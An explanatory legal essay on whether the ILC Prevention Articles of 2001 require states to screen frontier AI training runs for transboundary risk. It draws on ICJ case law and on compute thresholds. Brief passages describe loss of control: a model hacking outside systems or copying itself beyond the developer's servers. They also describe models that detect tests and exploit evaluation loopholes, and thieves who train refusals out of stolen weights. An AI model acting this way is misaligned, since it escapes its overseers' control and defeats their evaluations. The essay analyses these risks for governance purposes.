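# Deciding in advance which AI training runs carry a risk of significant transboundary harm

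## What do the Prevention Articles require, and what is a training run?

Under international law, a state has duties towards other countries when people on its territory do things that damage them. In the classic case, the Trail Smelter arbitration, a tribunal told Canada to make sure that fumes from a Canadian smelter stopped damaging the American state of Washington. In 2001 the International Law Commission, the United Nations body of legal experts that codifies and develops international law, finished nineteen articles on what a state must do earlier, while harm is still only a risk. The articles and the Commission's explanatory notes make up the *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001), or Prevention Articles for short.

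The examples in those notes are refineries, power stations, dams and nuclear plants. Training an AI model, by contrast, is a large computing job in a data centre. But some governments and researchers fear that a model trained in one country could help to cause deaths or wreck infrastructure in another. To apply the Prevention Articles to AI, a state would have to work out, before any harm occurred, which training runs carry that risk.

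### Where the Articles came from

The Articles cover activities, such as running a factory or a reactor, that may injure people across a border even when they break no rule and their operators take every care. As Pemmaraju (2023) recounts in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*, the Commission had worked since 1955 on the responsibility of states for wrongful acts, which did not cover such cases. In 1978 it opened a separate topic for them. Members then argued for years about who should pay after an accident, and in 1997 the Commission decided to finish the rules on prevention first. Pemmaraju, appointed that year as Special Rapporteur (the member who prepares the drafts), saw the text through to 2001.

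The Articles are not a treaty, but the UN General Assembly has repeatedly commended them to governments, most recently on the recommendation in its *Consideration of prevention of transboundary harm from hazardous activities* (2022). According to Pemmaraju, courts have confirmed the Articles' main components as customary law, the unwritten law that binds all states.

### The order of duties

Under the basic duty in Article 3, the State of origin must take all appropriate measures to prevent significant transboundary harm or, where it cannot rule the harm out, to minimize the risk. The State of origin is the state in whose territory, or under whose jurisdiction or control, someone plans or carries out the activity. The duty is one of conduct, so a state that takes the care expected of a good government has complied even if harm follows.

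Articles 6 to 9 set out a procedure for meeting that duty. Under article 6, nobody may start a covered activity without prior authorization from the State of origin. Under article 7, that State must base its decision on an assessment of the harm the activity could do abroad. If the assessment indicates a risk of significant harm, article 8 requires the State of origin to notify the State likely to be affected and share the technical information behind the assessment. It must then wait up to six months for a reply before deciding whether to authorize the activity. Either State can request consultations under article 9, but the State likely to be affected has no veto.

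The articles list authorization before assessment, but in practice the state assesses, notifies, waits and decides before the operator may begin. When the operator is a private company, as most AI developers are, the state does not have to do all the technical work itself. The International Law Commission says in its commentary that it expects operators to carry out most assessments under state guidelines. The state then designates an authority to evaluate the assessment and accepts responsibility for the conclusions.

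All of these steps depend on first finding that an activity is covered. Authorization and assessment apply only to an activity "within the scope of the present articles", and the Commission notes that a state need not demand a risk assessment for every activity on its territory. It suggests that states look instead for outward signs, such as the energy source a plant uses, its distance from the border, or its use of substances that treaties list as dangerous. So a state has to judge roughly whether an activity is covered before anyone does the detailed study that would show how dangerous it is.

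Two disputes between Costa Rica and Nicaragua over works along the San Juan River, which the International Court of Justice ruled on together in 2015, show how much depends on that judgement. According to Pemmaraju, the Court found that Nicaragua's dredging carried no risk of significant transboundary harm, so Nicaragua had no duty to carry out an environmental impact assessment or to notify or consult Costa Rica. Costa Rica, however, had broken its obligation by building a road beside the river without an assessment, even though Nicaragua could not prove that the road had done it significant harm. A finding of no risk removes every later duty, so if the finding is wrong, the neighbouring state may never hear about the project.

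A state also cannot avoid the question by failing to look for risks. The International Law Commission reads article 3 as requiring states to take appropriate measures to identify risky activities. It describes this duty as a continuing one, though it gave states no list of such activities. The International Court of Justice took a similar view of environmental harm in its 2025 opinion on climate change. A commentary on the international-law site Völkerrechtsblog quotes the Court's view that a state fails in its due diligence if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks".

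### The four conditions

Article 1, together with the definitions in article 2, sets four conditions for an activity to be covered.

The Articles apply only to activities that international law does not prohibit. This condition lets a neighbouring state insist on precautions without first proving that the activity is illegal, and the state can still argue later that it is. No general rule of international law forbids training an AI model, so training runs generally meet the condition.

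The activity must also have a State of origin, meaning a state where it takes place or which otherwise has jurisdiction or control over it. Territory counts most, so if two states have competing claims to jurisdiction, the one where the activity takes place prevails. If a company with headquarters in one country trains a model in a rented data centre in another, the State of origin is probably the country with the data centre. If several states have jurisdiction at once, each must comply, jointly where appropriate. A training run spread across data centres in three countries could have three States of origin.

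The Prevention Articles apply only to activities that carry a risk of causing significant transboundary harm. Transboundary harm is harm to persons, property or the environment in places under another state's jurisdiction or control, whether or not the two states are neighbours. It is harder to determine how likely and how large the harm must be, and the answer matters a good deal for AI.

Finally, the activity must cause the harm through its physical consequences. The Commission added this condition to exclude the foreign effects of monetary and socio-economic policy. It wanted the link between activity and harm to arise from the very nature of the activity. In its example of a weapons stockpile, an explosion at the depot counts as a consequence of storing the weapons, because the materials are explosive, but the weapons' later use in a war does not.

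Lawyers can dispute which side of that line AI training falls on, because the electricity and the chips are physical but most of the feared harm would come through a later act by a person or by the model. Coco and Dias (2024), in *'Handle with Care'*, accept that the Articles deal only with physical effects but argue that the customary no-harm principle behind them also reaches some non-physical harm. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, instead derive a duty to regulate AI development from the precautionary principle and the right to life. The discussion from here on concerns what a state would have to do if training can meet the condition.

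### From plan to release

An AI model of the relevant kind is a huge collection of numbers, called parameters or weights, that a computer uses to turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Training sets these numbers through repeated small adjustments. A training run is one computing job, or a planned series of them, that produces or substantially changes a model.

A training run starts as a plan in which the developer decides how large the model will be, what data it will learn from, and how many chips will train it for how long. Those choices fix the training compute, which developers count in FLOP. One FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for fractions and very large values. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take a chip that does 10¹⁵ operations a second more than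 3,000 years; 100,000 such chips at full speed would need about twelve days. At the planning stage, the developer knows the budget, the hardware and its location, and what its earlier models could do. It may have trained some small trial versions, but it cannot observe the new model because that model does not exist yet.

Pretraining comes next and can last for weeks or months. The model processes a very large body of text, and often images and other data, and learns to predict what follows. The text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training program adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

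The standard measure of progress is the pretraining loss, which developers compute on held-out data, meaning text that they kept out of the training set. If the model gave the correct tokens the probabilities p₁, p₂, and so on up to pₙ, the loss is

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

A lower loss is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in ten would have a loss of about 2.3. At one in two, the loss would be about 0.69, and at a probability of one, it would be zero. Some papers call this quantity log-perplexity.

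A developer can follow the loss throughout pretraining and will quickly notice if something has broken, but can learn much less from it about the model's dangers. The loss is an average over all the held-out data, including recipes, court judgments and computer code, so a model could become much better at finding security flaws in software while the average hardly moved. Developers can also save and test copies of the unfinished model, but a model straight out of pretraining tends to continue a text rather than carry out an instruction, and it may do badly at tasks that it will manage easily a few weeks later.

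Post-training brings out much of that ability. The developer shows the model examples of good answers and then relies heavily on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and the training program strengthens whatever led to high scores. This teaches the model to reason through long problems, use tools such as a web browser or a command line, and refuse some requests. A developer can post-train the same pretrained model many times and get different abilities each time. At this stage, the developer has scores on the training tasks and can watch a working system.

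Testing happens throughout this process but is most informative near the end. In a capability evaluation, testers give the model tasks, including dangerous ones such as breaking into a practice computer network, and record how far it gets. The results are direct evidence about a real model, but they cover only what the testers thought to try.

Many developers then use the model inside the company before releasing it, or without ever releasing it. It may write code and run experiments there, sometimes with wide access to the company's own systems. Developers who release a model usually either keep it on their own computers and let customers send it requests, or publish the weights for anyone to download. A developer can withdraw access to a model it hosts, but nobody can recall copies of published weights. Large numbers of users also find uses that no tester tried, so people know most about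 a model after its release.

### How harm could cross a border

The harm feared from a training run would come later, through the model it produces, unlike a smelter's fumes, which escape while the furnace burns. That harm could reach another country in several ways.

The simplest way a model could cause transboundary harm is through misuse. A criminal group or a foreign government could use it to find weaknesses in a hospital's or power company's network and break in, or someone could use it to help make a biological weapon. The user, the victims and the developer may be in three different countries. The developer can train the model to refuse such requests and watch for suspicious ones, but those safeguards do little if somebody steals the model. The weights are a computer file, and a thief with enough computing power to run the copy can try to train the refusals out of it. Theft can happen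 well before any release, as soon as the weights are worth stealing.

The third route is loss of control, in which the model takes harmful actions that its operators did not authorize and cannot easily stop. For example, it might break into outside systems during a task or copy itself to computers that the developer does not run. This too could begin during testing or internal use, so a state that waited until release to consider the risks would leave two of the three routes unaddressed until then.

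In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) lists sudden forms of cross-border AI harm, including cyberattacks and AI-enabled military systems that start or escalate a conflict. Tran notes that technical and policy experts still disagree about how likely catastrophic cases are, how they would come about and when. The paper also gives much smaller examples, such as an Australian mayor who considered legal action after ChatGPT falsely implicated him in a bribery scandal. That harm crossed a border, but it hardly justifies requiring a government to authorize a model's training in advance.

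To separate the runs that might justify such a step from the many that do not, a state can look at the computing power a run will use, forecasts of what the finished model will be able to do, and tests of the model itself. The earlier the evidence is available, the less a state can learn from it about the model. The planned computing power is known before training starts, but it measures only the size of the run. Forecasts are more closely related to the abilities that matter, but they are still predictions. Tests provide evidence from the model itself, but they can't be done until there is a model to test.

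Some proposals already combine compute and capability criteria. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, describes an international reference band of roughly 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP, to be paired with demonstrated capabilities well beyond the previous state of the art. A regulator could check the compute criterion against a training plan, but could check the capability criterion only after the model had been trained.

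## How likely and how large must the harm be?

The Prevention Articles set no minimum probability and no minimum amount of damage. Article 2(a) defines "risk of causing significant transboundary harm" as a single expression that includes both a high probability of significant harm and a low probability of disastrous harm. The International Law Commission explains that the threshold depends on the combined effect of how probable an accident is and how much injury it would cause. It took the idea from a 1990 UN code of conduct on accidental pollution of rivers and lakes.

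The Commission defines "significant" harm as more than detectable, but not necessarily serious or substantial. The harm must be a real detrimental effect on something such as health, property, industry or farming in the other state, and it must be measurable by factual and objective standards. States have to tolerate smaller effects of one another's lawful activities. The threshold can change over time, because people may come to value something whose loss once seemed unimportant. A cyberattack that closed a foreign hospital for several days would probably count as significant, but a rise in junk email probably would not. The Commission only hints at what "disastrous" means, by describing ultrahazardous activities as ones whose danger people rarely expect to materialize, but which might have grave effects if it did.

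### Four invented runs

Suppose a government must classify four planned training runs and, unrealistically, knows the odds.

| Planned run | Possible harm abroad | Chance | Do the Articles cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. A model specialized in hacking, with weights for anyone to download | Criminals use it to close several hospitals for days | 6 in 10 | Yes: high probability of significant harm |
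| B. A very large general model with strong safeguards | Someone uses it to start an epidemic that kills a million people | 1 in 1,000 | Yes, if 1 in 1,000 counts as a low probability rather than a negligible one |
| C. The same general model with no safeguards | The same epidemic | 3 in 10 | Yes: high probability of disastrous harm |
| D. A small translation model | A mistranslated label injures patients at one clinic | 1 in 100,000 | No: very low probability of merely significant harm |

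Runs A and B match the two halves of the definition. Article 2(a) does not mention a run like C, but the Commission chose the word "includes" to show that the two halves describe a spectrum, and a run that is worse than both A and B must fall within it. The Commission expressly leaves out cases like D. Many other runs could fall between these cases. For example, a run with a 1 in 20 chance of an attack that kills several hundred people fits neither half exactly, but the combined effect of its probability and harm is surely large enough to qualify.

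Run B is the difficult one, because the Commission gives no figure for "low". One way to combine probability and size is to multiply them:

1/1,000 × 1,000,000 deaths = 1,000 expected deaths

Run B easily qualifies under this method, because no government would call the certain loss of 1,000 foreign lives insignificant. But a one-in-a-billion chance of killing all eight billion people on Earth would also qualify, since it works out to eight expected deaths. Anyone could then bring almost any activity under the Articles by describing a bad enough outcome, and the Commission wanted a definition that would not impose duties on "virtually any activity". Multiplying probability by harm is useful for ranking runs whose odds are known, but it can't be the whole test.

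Nuclear power offers a better comparison, since the Commission gives the nuclear field as an example of ultrahazardous activity. In 1999 the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the International Atomic Energy Agency, set a target for existing plants of less than one severe reactor core accident per 10,000 years of a plant's operation. Many such accidents would release little radiation outside the plant, so the target for a large release is lower still. If the Articles cover an activity with those odds, a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe is large enough to count.

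The risk also grows when a state permits many runs. If each of 200 runs carried an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18 per cent. In its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice said that states must assess the possible cumulative effects of the activities planned under their jurisdiction, including activities that would matter little in isolation. The probability of catastrophe also accumulates across training runs, although a state could object that the Court was discussing greenhouse gases, which physically accumulate, while training runs do not. A government that assessed each run separately could approve all 200 without noticing the combined risk.

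### What a properly informed observer would know

Nobody knows how likely a training run is to go badly, and the people closest to it disagree about the odds. The law therefore has to specify whose view counts.

The International Law Commission treats risk as objective, meaning the appreciation of possible harm that a properly informed observer had, or ought to have had, when the activity took place. The developer's own belief does not decide whether a training run carries a risk. A run carries one if published experiments show that similar models can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, even if the company sincerely thinks its next model will be harmless. But if a model causes damage by a route that no properly informed observer could have been aware of, the run that produced it did not involve a risk in the legal sense, however bad the damage was.

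In its notes on article 3, the Commission concludes from this that the State of origin does not generally bear the risk of unforeseeable consequences. The State also has a continuing duty to identify risky activities, which keeps this rule from rewarding governments for knowing as little as possible. It must make reasonable efforts to inform itself and keep up with technological change, so a consequence is hard to call unforeseeable if an ordinary inquiry would have revealed it.

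How much the observer knows about the particular run matters more for AI than it did for smelters, because the most useful evidence is often private. A developer's unpublished tests and small trial models may reveal more about the next model than everything in the scientific literature. The Commission does not say whether its observer has seen such material. The words "ought to have had" suggest that the observer knows at least what the state could have learned by asking, since a state that requires authorization can also require developers to answer its questions. On that reading, the observer is assumed to have this knowledge even if the government never gave itself the power to ask.

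The climate opinion supports this reading. The International Court of Justice said that due diligence requires states to actively seek the scientific information they need to assess how probable and serious a harm is. The Court made an allowance for states that lack the capacity to obtain such information or act on it. A country with the data centres and electricity for the largest training runs would struggle to claim that allowance.

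The observer's knowledge also changes with time. In the Commission's example, a safe reservoir may become dangerous after an earthquake, or new research may reveal a weakness in its materials, and the Articles then begin to apply to its operation. Similarly, researchers might discover a year after an AI model is trained that a cheap additional program lets it carry out attacks it could not manage before. The risk of a new run to develop that model further would then be assessed with this knowledge, though the original run would not become risky in hindsight.

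### How courts have handled the first look

The International Court of Justice (2010) considered the rough judgement that comes before any full study in Argentina's case against Uruguay over two pulp mills that Uruguay had authorized on their shared river. A 1975 treaty required a country planning such works to inform a joint river body (CARU, its Spanish acronym), which then had 30 days to determine "on a preliminary basis" whether the plan might cause significant damage to the other country. If CARU thought it might, or could not decide in time, the first country had to notify its neighbour in detail, so doubt also led to more scrutiny.

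Argentina and Uruguay disagreed about how developed a plan had to be before CARU could usefully review it. Argentina thought a very early plan would do. Uruguay wanted to wait for all the technical data, arguing that CARU could not otherwise tell whether the mills might do damage. The Court held that a country must inform CARU as soon as its plan is developed enough for a preliminary view, and in any event before it grants the first environmental authorization. The information need not amount to a full impact assessment, because at that stage CARU decides only whether the plan falls under the procedure. Uruguay broke the treaty by authorizing both mills without supplying the information.

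An AI developer could make almost the same argument as Uruguay, since full technical data about a model do not exist until after training. The Court answered that a preliminary view requires much less. However, its answer relied on the wording of one treaty and on a body the two countries had created for the purpose.

The Court also held that, under general international law, a state must carry out an environmental impact assessment where a proposed industrial activity risks significant harm across a border. Uruguay accepted that it had to assess the mill, but argued that it did not have to consider "remote or purely speculative risks". The Court did not include this exception in the rule. It left each state to decide what the assessment should cover, taking into account the nature and size of the project, its likely harm and the need for due diligence.

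Five years later, the International Court of Justice's *Judgment of 16 December 2015* (2015), on the San Juan River disputes, extended the rule beyond industry to any proposed activity that may significantly harm another state's environment. It also made it part of general law that a state must ascertain, before starting such an activity, whether there is a risk of significant transboundary harm. A preliminary assessment is one acceptable way to do this, and the evaluation must be objective and consider all the relevant circumstances.

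The Court relied on expert evidence to clear Nicaragua's dredging. In 2006 Nicaragua studied the likely effects on its own environment and also concluded that the work would not significantly affect the flow of the Colorado River in Costa Rica. Experts for both countries later agreed with that conclusion.

Costa Rica said that it, too, had made a preliminary assessment before building its road. According to its lawyers, officials had found no risk because the works were modest, partly followed existing tracks and could at worst add some sediment to a river that already carried plenty. But Costa Rica produced no evidence that it had done so, and the Court therefore evaluated the project itself, as it stood at the end of 2010. The road was nearly 160 kilometres long and followed the river for 108 kilometres. About half of that stretch lay within 100 metres of the bank, and in places the road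 came within five metres. Builders would often work on slopes, and almost a quarter of the road would cross land that had been forest. Hurricanes or earthquakes could send more soil into the water, and there were protected wetlands nearby. The Court concluded that these facts together amounted to a risk of significant transboundary harm.

Nearly all of these facts were available from a map and a construction plan, and the Court did not need sediment measurements to find a risk. A state could assess a training run in the same way, starting from its size, the model's intended uses, who will have access to it and what the developer's previous models could do. The state would be wise to keep a record of its assessment, because the Court gave no weight to one that Costa Rica described but could not produce.

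Costa Rica's other defences are also relevant to AI. It had carried out several studies after most of the construction was finished, but the Court held that these examined damage already done and could not replace an assessment of future risk. Costa Rica also relied on a national emergency, though the government had issued its emergency decree only after work began. The Court held that an exemption in domestic law does not affect the international duty, and that there had been no emergency serious enough to justify building without an assessment. It left open whether a genuine emergency could ever excuse a state from the assessment. A state that hurried a training run because a rival country was about to overtake it might try the same defence.

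*Can International Law Limit Our Technological Imagination?* (Sulyok, 2025) applies the duty of prevention to another largely untried technology, cooling the Earth by reflecting sunlight back into space. It points out that no judgment had yet found a breach of the forward-looking side of the duty where no material harm had occurred, although legal scholars accept that such a breach is possible. The road ruling comes close, since Costa Rica lost without proof of significant harm, but it lost because it had omitted a required procedure. If no harm occurred, a state that carefully assessed a dangerous run before permitting it would be much harder to hold responsible than a state that made no assessment.

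### When the science is unsettled

Everyone agreed that soil from the road would run downhill, but experts dispute how AI could cause the worst harms as well as how likely those harms are. A state might therefore argue that it can find no risk until the science is settled.

The International Court of Justice rejected that kind of argument in its climate opinion, saying that states should not refrain from preventive action, or delay it, because of scientific uncertainty. It relied on Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration, a UN statement on environment and development. Under that principle, where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, states may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The International Law Commission had cited the same principle in its notes on article 3. The Court took its test of "plausible indications",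 which a state may not disregard, from a 2011 opinion on deep seabed mining.

The Institute of International Law's *Harm Prevention Rules Applicable to the Environment of Areas Beyond National Jurisdiction* (2025), a resolution adopted the following month, applies the test directly to initial screening. A state must ensure that an activity is assessed before permitting it if there are plausible indications that it may cause harm. The Institute is a private association of lawyers, and its resolution concerns the high seas, the deep seabed and the atmosphere outside national airspace, so it does not govern harm to another state. But it repeats the two-part definition of risk from the Prevention Articles almost word for word and adds that long-term impacts count.

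Precaution reduces the amount of proof a state needs before it must investigate a possible harm. The indication of harm must still be plausible, which requires an account of how the harm would come about and some evidence that the steps are possible. The one-in-a-billion story fails this test, even though multiplying likelihood by harm seemed to favour it. The legal basis for precaution is also weaker outside environmental law. The Prevention Articles protect people and property as well as the environment, but the Court developed its reasoning for environmental damage, and a state resisting the use of precaution for AI could fairly point this out.

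### Frontier training in late 2026

How would a properly informed observer today assess the risk of harm from a frontier training run, meaning one intended to produce one of the world's most capable models?

The observer would probably begin with *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the scientific evidence on general-purpose AI. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) led the writing, and the countries at the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England commissioned the series. More than 100 experts contributed to this edition and kept full control of the text, while 29 countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD nominated members of its advisory panel. According to the announcement on PR Newswire (2026), the experts found that AI abilities had continued to improve rapidly, especially in mathematics, coding and autonomous operation. The AI Governance Tracker's summary, also titled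 *International AI Safety Report 2026*, adds that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and that some find loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities may go unnoticed before release. More reassuringly, the experts found that current systems lacked the abilities for a full loss of control, although they were improving in the relevant areas.

An observer in December should not rely too heavily on that last finding. It was published in February, and models have advanced considerably since then. It also describes systems that already existed, rather than the one a developer is planning, and it does not rule out misuse by criminals or foreign governments.

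The observer would have to turn to surveys for numbers. The largest well-known one, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024), covered 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. About 68 per cent thought that good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Yet between 38 and 51 per cent, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. The median answer was 5 per cent for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment from future AI advances in general, but 10 per cent for the same outcome through a human inability to control AI. The second event is part of the first, so it cannot be more likely. Different people answered the two questions, and the gap suggests that many had no firm estimate in mind. They also answered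 in late 2023, when they were thinking about systems very different from today's.

Even a reliable figure of this sort would not give the risk of one run. Suppose the true chance of catastrophe from all future AI were 5 per cent, spread evenly over 500 frontier runs. Each run would then carry a chance of about 1 in 10,000. If a sceptic put the total at 0.1 per cent, each run would carry about 1 in 500,000. Real risk would not be spread evenly, and most of it would presumably come from the few most capable models. But in this example two informed people differ by a factor of 50 about a single authorization. Multiplying the probability by the harm would not settle their disagreement, because even the sceptic's figure implies thousands of expected deaths if the catastrophe is as bad as extinction. Their real disagreement is about whether either figure rests on evidence.

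In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. All three companies have since published safety policies that name abilities that would call for stronger protection, such as substantial help with biological weapons. Under an objective standard, neither a developer's alarm nor its confidence determines whether a legal risk exists. But the statement and policies make it difficult for a developer's home state to call such harms unforeseeable. Critics reply that talk of extinction is not clearly an admission against interest, because it makes a product sound powerful and may encourage rules that small competitors cannot afford.

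Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, give one of the fullest versions of the sceptical case. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organizations adopt new tools slowly even when the tools improve fast. They argue that a model does damage only when people give it access and power, and that people can limit both. They think the best place to stop misuse is close to the target, through measures such as stronger computer security, and that defenders can also use AI to find weaknesses. They call catastrophic loss of control a speculative risk, meaning that nobody knows whether its true probability is above zero, and they doubt that policy should rest on estimates of that probability. They add that restricting who may build models could also do harm by concentrating power in a few companies.

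This argument is close to Uruguay's claim that a state need not assess purely speculative risks. Rapid progress in the models does not refute it, because much of the argument concerns how people will use them. It is a stronger objection to treating every large run as a probable catastrophe than to holding an inquiry. Nobody can tell from general considerations how quickly companies will give a particular model access to important systems, or how well hospitals abroad are defended, so any competent first look by a state would have to ask about both.

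A properly informed observer would probably find plausible indications of risk in frontier training as a class. An international scientific review and the developers themselves describe ways in which serious harm could occur, and critics mostly dispute how likely that harm is and what to do about it. A state that hosted such a run and made no inquiry would be in roughly Costa Rica's position. It is harder to say that any one run involves a risk in the sense of article 2(a). For that question, the part of the definition covering a high probability of significant harm may be more useful to a regulator than the part covering a low probability of disastrous harm. A state can find a high probability of significant harm without taking any view on extinction, for example from past misuse of similar models and from tests of how well they break into practice networks. It would still need to ask what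 the new model adds. If criminals can already download something nearly as good, another run may change the risk to a hospital abroad very little, whereas the first model to make a new kind of attack cheap could change it a great deal.

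## Why did the International Law Commission not list the hazardous activities?

Members of the International Law Commission argued for more than a decade about whether to attach a list of hazardous activities to the Prevention Articles before deciding against it. A rule that covers every training run above a certain size is a list with one entry, so their reasons are relevant to AI.

### The argument over an annex

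Julio Barboza, an Argentine lawyer, was Special Rapporteur from 1985 to 1996. By 1990 some members of the Commission, and some delegates in the General Assembly's legal committee, had asked for a list. Barboza explained in *Sixth Report on International Liability for Injurious Consequences* (1990) that some of them wanted experts to revise it from time to time and governments to approve the changes. Others would have settled for a list that only gave guidance. Barboza accepted that a list had the great advantage of fixing the scope of the rules precisely, and that states would find the rules easier to accept if they knew the limits of their future liability.

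He still thought a list of activities was unsuitable for a worldwide treaty, and he proposed a list of dangerous substances instead. He took the idea from draft rules on compensation that experts had prepared for the Council of Europe. Under his text, an activity would involve risk if someone produced, stored, moved or discharged substances such as explosives, carcinogens or corrosive materials. The text also covered the release of dangerous microbes or genetically altered organisms, and technologies that produce hazardous radiation. An annex would name the substances and could limit an entry to certain quantities or concentrations.

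Barboza meant the list to work as a warning. An operator and its government already had to investigate if a simple look at the facts suggested a risk, and the list would make handling a listed substance reason enough to investigate. They might still find no danger to other countries, for example because an explosives factory stood far from any border. An activity could also fall under the rules because of an unlisted substance with the same known effects.

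The International Law Commission (1993) recorded the debate that followed in its yearbook for 1990. Some members welcomed an illustrative list that would be updated whenever necessary. Others would accept only an exhaustive list, because a partial one would leave states unsure exactly what their obligations covered. A third group wanted no list. They thought that an innocent victim deserved compensation whether or not the activity had looked risky beforehand, and that a general definition of risk was enough for the rules on prevention.

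Some members also found a gap in the proposal. Barboza's definition would apparently have left out dams, which can cause harm across a border without any dangerous substance, radiation or altered organism. In his summing-up, Barboza said that even an exhaustive list could not automatically determine whether an activity carried a significant risk. Somebody would always have to assess the circumstances, including the quantity of the substance and the distance to the border.

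In 1995 the Commission asked a nine-member working group to identify the covered activities. The International Law Commission's *Report of the Working Group on International Liability for Injurious Consequences* (1995) acknowledged a concern that definitions alone gave states too little guidance to carry out their duties. But the group called a list premature. It reasoned that the scope's required precision would depend on what a state or company might have to pay for, which the Commission had not yet settled. The group postponed the question until the liability rules were complete. In the meantime, it told members to take their general idea of the topic from the lists in three recent European treaties.

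That plan was not carried out. The Commission finished the Prevention Articles in 2001, five years before its principles on compensation, and by then the debate over a list had changed. The International Law Commission's *Report of the Working Group on International Liability for Injurious Consequences* (1996) described two views. Some members thought that any list would be incomplete, would need changing as technology changed, and could not reflect how much risk depends on circumstances. Others were open to a list but wanted to wait until the articles were more settled, then leave the work to technical experts at the diplomatic conference that would turn the articles into a treaty. The International Law Commission (1998) repeated both views when it provisionally adopted the articles.

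In its final notes of 2001, the Commission kept only the objections to a list and presented them as its own. States have never held the conference that the other members were waiting for, so technical experts have not drawn up the list.

### What the Commission decided in 2001

The International Law Commission calls an annex of activities "functionally not essential" in its notes on article 1. It expected such a list to omit activities that belonged on it and to become outdated quickly as technology evolved. It also objected that the risk of an activity comes mainly from the particular application, the context and the manner of operation, which a generic list could not capture. In 1990, Barboza gave the example of 200,000 tons of petroleum in a ship, which are dangerous because of the way people are handling them, since the ship may be wrecked off a country's coast.

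The Commission made an exception for certain ultrahazardous activities, and named the nuclear field and outer space. The risk of these activities depends much less on the particular application, and states have mostly regulated them separately.

The Commission left states free to specify the covered activities in regional or bilateral agreements or in their own legislation, instead of listing them in an annex. It also suggested that states consult other treaties. If a treaty lists an activity as presumptively harmful, that may be another sign that the Prevention Articles apply to it. A state that wants a list for AI training can therefore write one, but its duty to identify risky activities would continue after it wrote the list.

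### How treaties with lists work

The *Convention on Environmental Impact Assessment* (1991), usually called the Espoo Convention, requires governments to notify their neighbours of certain planned projects. A project must normally be both on the treaty's list and likely to cause a significant adverse impact across a border, according to *The right to have your voice heard and the Espoo Convention*, a public guide from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which administers the treaty. Some countries apply the treaty to a longer list of their own.

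The list is in Appendix I, and many of its entries have a minimum size. The amended version published by the United Nations includes plants that turn at least 500 metric tons of coal a day into gas or liquid. It includes nuclear power stations of any size, but other thermal power stations only if their heat output is at least 300 megawatts, so a 299-megawatt coal-fired station is not listed even if it stands beside the border.

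Negotiators could have chosen another threshold. *Annex I* of the Aarhus Convention (1998), a treaty on the public's right to take part in environmental decisions, includes thermal power stations from 50 megawatts. The Aarhus figure measures heat input and the Espoo figure heat output, but that cannot explain a sixfold difference. Each threshold reflects a judgement about which projects are worth the trouble of a particular procedure, not a point at which a power station becomes dangerous.

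The Espoo Convention also lets any country concerned start discussions about whether to treat an unlisted project as if it were listed. The general criteria in Appendix III are whether the project is large for its type, whether its location is sensitive, and whether its effects would be especially complex or severe. However, the countries have to agree, so the one planning the project can refuse. The treaty's inquiry procedure, which deals with disputes over listed projects, does not remove that power.

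The 1992 Convention on the Transboundary Effects of Industrial Accidents is closer to Barboza's proposal. It lists hazardous substances and sets a threshold quantity for each. It covers an activity if at least that quantity is or may be present and an accident could have effects across a border. Two factories that use the same chemical may have different obligations because one stores more of it or is nearer to another country.

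Under both treaties, the duty to notify depends on the risk of transboundary harm as well as on whether the activity is listed. A large power station deep inside a large country may therefore need no notification.

### An entry for large training runs

A state could add "training runs above a stated size" to its national list and measure size in FLOP, as some existing laws do with thresholds of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶. Each of the Commission's objections would apply to this entry, some more strongly than others.

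The entry would miss some dangerous training runs. A small model trained mainly on genetic data, or on examples of computer break-ins, might be dangerous and fall far below the threshold, much as the dam fell outside Barboza's definition. A developer could also give a large existing model a dangerous ability in a short post-training run, which would seem tiny if the regulator counted it separately from the original training. But the Espoo negotiators faced the same problem and added general criteria for unlisted projects. A state could add such criteria to its own law, and its regulator could then review a small run without another country's agreement.

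Changing technology is a greater difficulty for AI than for power stations. A power station with a heat output of 300 megawatts does much the same job today as in 1991. But as developers learn to train models more efficiently, the same number of FLOP produces a more capable model, so the entry would gradually miss runs that its drafters meant to catch. If computing also became cheaper, ordinary companies might cross the threshold with harmless models.

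States are slow to amend a list in a treaty. The original list in the Espoo Convention did not include wind farms. In 2004 the parties adopted a revised list that included them, but it came into force only in 2017. A compute threshold that took thirteen years to update would be useless for most of that time. A national regulator could review its threshold every year, which is a good reason to set the number in a regulation rather than in a treaty.

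The Commission's point about context is the hardest to answer. Of the invented runs discussed earlier, B would produce a general model with safeguards, and C would produce the same model without them. The two runs would be practically the same size, but an epidemic would be 300 times more likely without the safeguards. A regulator also cannot learn from a run's size who will have access to the model or how well the company guards the weights against theft.

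Location matters less for AI than it did for the Commission's examples, however. Barboza's remote explosives factory posed no danger abroad because an explosion there could not reach the border. A thief can copy a model's weights to another continent, and a criminal can use a model to attack a hospital anywhere with an internet connection. A regulator can therefore largely ignore how far the data centre is from the border.

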